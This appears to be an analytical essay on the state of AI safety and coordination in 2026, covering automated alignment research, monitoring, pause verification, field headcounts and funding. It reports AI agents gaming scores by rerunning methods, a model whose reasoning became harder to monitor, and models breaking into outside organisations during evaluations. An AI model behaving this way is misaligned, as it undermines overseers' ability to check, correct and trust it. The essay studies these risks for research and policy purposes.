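The improvements had some side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points because each test had only a few hundred questions. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Those drops were within the margin of error, but their consistency suggests that part of the efficiency gap remains.

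Chen and colleagues also had one model try to align a more capable one, which is closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the model may do less well elsewhere.

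A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiment. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by luck. None of the 39 led to a method that Chen and colleagues reported. They note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. An agent has no measure to improve against if a failure is unknown, or appears only after a model has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. Their experiment makes the measurable part of alignment look much more tractable than it did a year earlier, but it is weak evidence about Hubinger's hard part, supervising a system whose work people cannot check.

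### Whether developers can still see what their models are doing

Current models usually write out some of their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use other models to scan it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This matters because monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour that training failed to prevent. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a model attempts something forbidden ten times, a monitor that catches 95 percent of attempts will miss at least one about 40 percent of the time, while one that catches 70 percent will miss at least one 97 percent of the time.

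Anthropic has had trouble with tests as well as monitoring. After its models broke into outside organisations during evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It also found that the biased reasoning had become less common in its newer production models, and suspects better training is the reason. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic could make progress on the failure once it knew about it, but it learned how serious the failure was only from a real incident.

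Developers summarise such findings in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Most of the ratings in them are the developers' own. OpenAI judged Astra's hacking ability under its own framework, and Anthropic assessed its own models for its February risk report. A severe rating is more believable than a mild one because it can delay the developer's product. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Outside reviews help, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's report did, but the same few funders support many of the reviewers. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer.

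These findings strengthen the case for working on independent testing more clearly than the case for working on alignment research in general. If developers can't tell which failures remain, it is hard to know whether another training method would help.

### What has been agreed, and whether it binds anyone

Coordination also produced more in 2026 than in earlier years, but little of it restricts what a developer may build.

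| Measure | Who it covers | Legally binding? | Does it limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised safety policy (February) | Anthropic | No | Only on conditions Anthropic sets |
| White House accord (September) | The companies that signed | No | No; it concerns internal controls and outside auditors |
| US–China dialogue on AI (from September) | The two governments | No | No |
| State audit laws | Developers within each law's scope | Yes | Only indirectly |

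Anthropic's revision in February was a step back because it dropped the company's unconditional pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A promise to hold back whatever a rival does is hard to keep, as the payoff table for developers A and B shows. A promise to pause if rivals also pause would avoid this problem, but the company would need a way to know that they had. Anthropic still delayed a training run in November, which suggests that a company can show restraint after dropping a pledge, though outsiders have less reason to count on it.

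A company can leave the White House accord without breaking any law. The accord may still matter if auditors find something that a company would be embarrassed to ignore, or if Congress later turns its terms into law. The dialogue between the United States and China is also useful mainly for what it might lead to. The two governments intended to hold a further exchange, and if they discuss AI incidents regularly, they could probably negotiate faster after a serious one.

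The state laws are the only measures in the table that a court can enforce. How much an audit reveals depends on what the law requires. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own safety policy could approve a company with a weak policy, while one who tests the model might find dangers the policy doesn't cover. No state can compel a developer in China to submit to an audit, and Congress could override the state laws, as a Senate draft proposed in September.

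Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that binding international limits will be harder to achieve for AI than they were for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He compares them on eight dimensions, and thinks that compliance is harder to verify for AI, that AI development is easier to enter, and that AI is harder to separate from ordinary economic activity. This is a preliminary working paper by a single author, and its index of difficulty depends on how severely he scores each obstacle. His point about entry is less convincing for frontier AI, which still requires a huge data centre and a supply of advanced chips.

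### What verifying a pause would need

To trust a pause, each side would need to know where the other's large collections of chips are, including undeclared ones, and what those chips are doing. Each side would also need some assurance that research elsewhere was not making the pause's limits obsolete, and a response ready if it caught a violation.

Working out what the chips are doing is especially hard if a pause lets companies keep serving their existing models to customers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and on the chips this looks much like answering customers' questions. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of a model each week to confirm nobody had changed it, but the company might be training a copy. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the computing. With the chips in the earlier treaty example, a company that diverted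 5 percent of a 100,000-chip data centre would reach the limit of 10^25 calculations in about 58 days.

When OpenAI paused training in September, the public had to take the company's word for when it stopped and resumed. Outside evaluators working inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, could confirm a pause at a company that wanted to prove it was keeping one, but a secret project would not let them in.

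Some money is now available for first steps. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier developers. An independent body would supervise the inspections, with help from the companies' own experts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, announced the prize, and it was still open on 1 November. The inspections would look for security risks such as leaks and escapes from test environments, so they would not verify a pause. But rivals would have to solve some of the problems that verifying a pause also involves, such as how to let an inspector see enough without revealing trade secrets.

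Verification looks like a good use of extra effort because engineers can make progress before governments agree to anything. It would be worth less if the main obstacle were that leaders do not want a pause.

### Counting the people

In the best-known count of people in the field, Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on everything else, including policy, governance and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put the figures at about 600 and 500 by September 2025. These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

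The two numbers depend heavily on how he sorts organisations. He counts about 100 evaluators at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute as technical. Much of their work is technical AI governance, because it helps companies and governments decide what to allow. He counts Epoch AI's 20 forecasters and data-gatherers, and ten people at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as non-technical, although much of their work is also technical. The table shows the effect of reclassifying each group in turn, starting from his list of 620 technical staff at active organisations.

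| Sorting | Technical | Governance and other | Technical staff per person in governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As McAleese sorts them | 620 | 500 | 1.24 |
| Evaluators moved to governance | 520 | 600 | 0.87 |
| Epoch AI and the US centre moved to technical | 650 | 470 | 1.38 |

Moving the evaluators out of the technical category is enough to turn a technical majority into a minority. Funders and research groups don't sort the work consistently either. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* groups technical AI governance with policy, law and international coordination. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a technical safety group's plan to open its own technical governance division.

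The counts also have large errors. Someone at one university centre thought it had 18 technical safety staff, but McAleese had listed ten. A member of another said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on relevant topics. The counts omit most academics outside safety organisations and many Chinese groups. Company staff are hard to count too, but the columnist Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

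Even exact figures would do little to settle where an added person counts most. On McAleese's sorting, one more person adds 0.16 percent to technical effort and 0.20 percent to governance, so if we consider only neglect, the governance recruit is worth about 1.24 times as much. If we count evaluators under governance instead, the technical recruit is worth slightly more. But people's estimates of how tractable the two problems are can easily differ by a factor of ten, which would far outweigh either ratio.

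### Counting the money

Funding has grown much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's figures for individual funders add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another, but the total has probably about tripled.

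Neither source divides the money between alignment and governance. Coefficient also funds policy work, but its billion does not explicitly include it. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. The Astralis Foundation, which concentrates on international cooperation and governance in Asia and Europe, planned to give less than that in all of 2026, roughly $100 million. Two examples cannot establish the overall split, but they make it likely that alignment gets more money than the headcounts suggest, partly because technical groups have to buy computing power.

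The source of the money also affects what it can pay for. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, might give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. It would be awkward for the foundation to fund a campaign for legal limits on OpenAI, and for the campaign to accept the grant. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient donates its stakes in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity so that its policy work stays independent of those companies. If much of the new money comes from people who became rich through AI, independent money for governance could become scarcer even as total funding grows.

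For now, a capable person is probably worth more to either field than a donation that would pay her salary. Coefficient says that it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. By one estimate, research fellowships were due to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and policy and governance programmes several hundred. Technical groups are short of senior researchers to supervise these newcomers. Governance groups seem to need experienced political operators, and people who understand both the technology and policy. A new graduate in machine learning may therefore add less to alignment than the field's importance suggests, while a senior engineer willing to learn how treaties work could be unusually valuable.

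### If AI takes over much of the technical research

If an agent costs $4 an hour and a person costs $150, it seems people should leave technical research to agents and work on coordination. When Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human idea to start from, those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so even an experienced researcher's guidance may add little on measurable problems. In coordination work, governments have to trust the people who advise them, and voters may reasonably want people to decide what risks they live with. Policy jobs can also require citizenship, a security clearance or years of personal contacts, which an agent can't supply.

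However, Chen and colleagues still see a role for people in choosing or building the tests and refining the most promising methods. Cheaper agents could make this work more valuable. A test that once guided a dozen experiments can now guide thousands, and a flaw in it would spoil them all.

The research that agents cannot do limits how much they can speed up alignment. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that alignment would take ten more years of human research, 60 percent of it on problems with a clear measure of success. If agents do that part ten times as fast, it takes about seven months instead of six years, but the other four years remain, for a total of 4.6 years. Even faster agents would save at most another seven months. Any further gain has to come from people's work on the remaining problems, or from finding ways to measure success on them.

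Now suppose that building dangerous systems would also have taken ten years, but that 90 percent of this work has a clear measure of success. Automation cuts the time to 1.9 years, so alignment, which would have been ready on time without automation, is now 2.7 years late. Developers would need an agreement to slow down for those 2.7 years, which is the strongest reason to think automation favours coordination. But automation also leaves less time to negotiate that agreement. Better research tools do not let a legislature pass laws ten times as fast, and if diplomacy needs five years, more diplomats may not help.

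AI agents could speed up some of the work on coordination, for instance by designing tamper-resistant chips or searching for flaws in an inspection scheme. But rival governments would be wary of a scheme that one side's AI had designed, and would want their own experts to check it.

As agents take over the routine search for training methods, alignment researchers could move to evaluating models, auditing developers and building ways to verify a pause. Few of them would make good diplomats, but these jobs use many of their existing skills, and both alignment and coordination need more people to do them.
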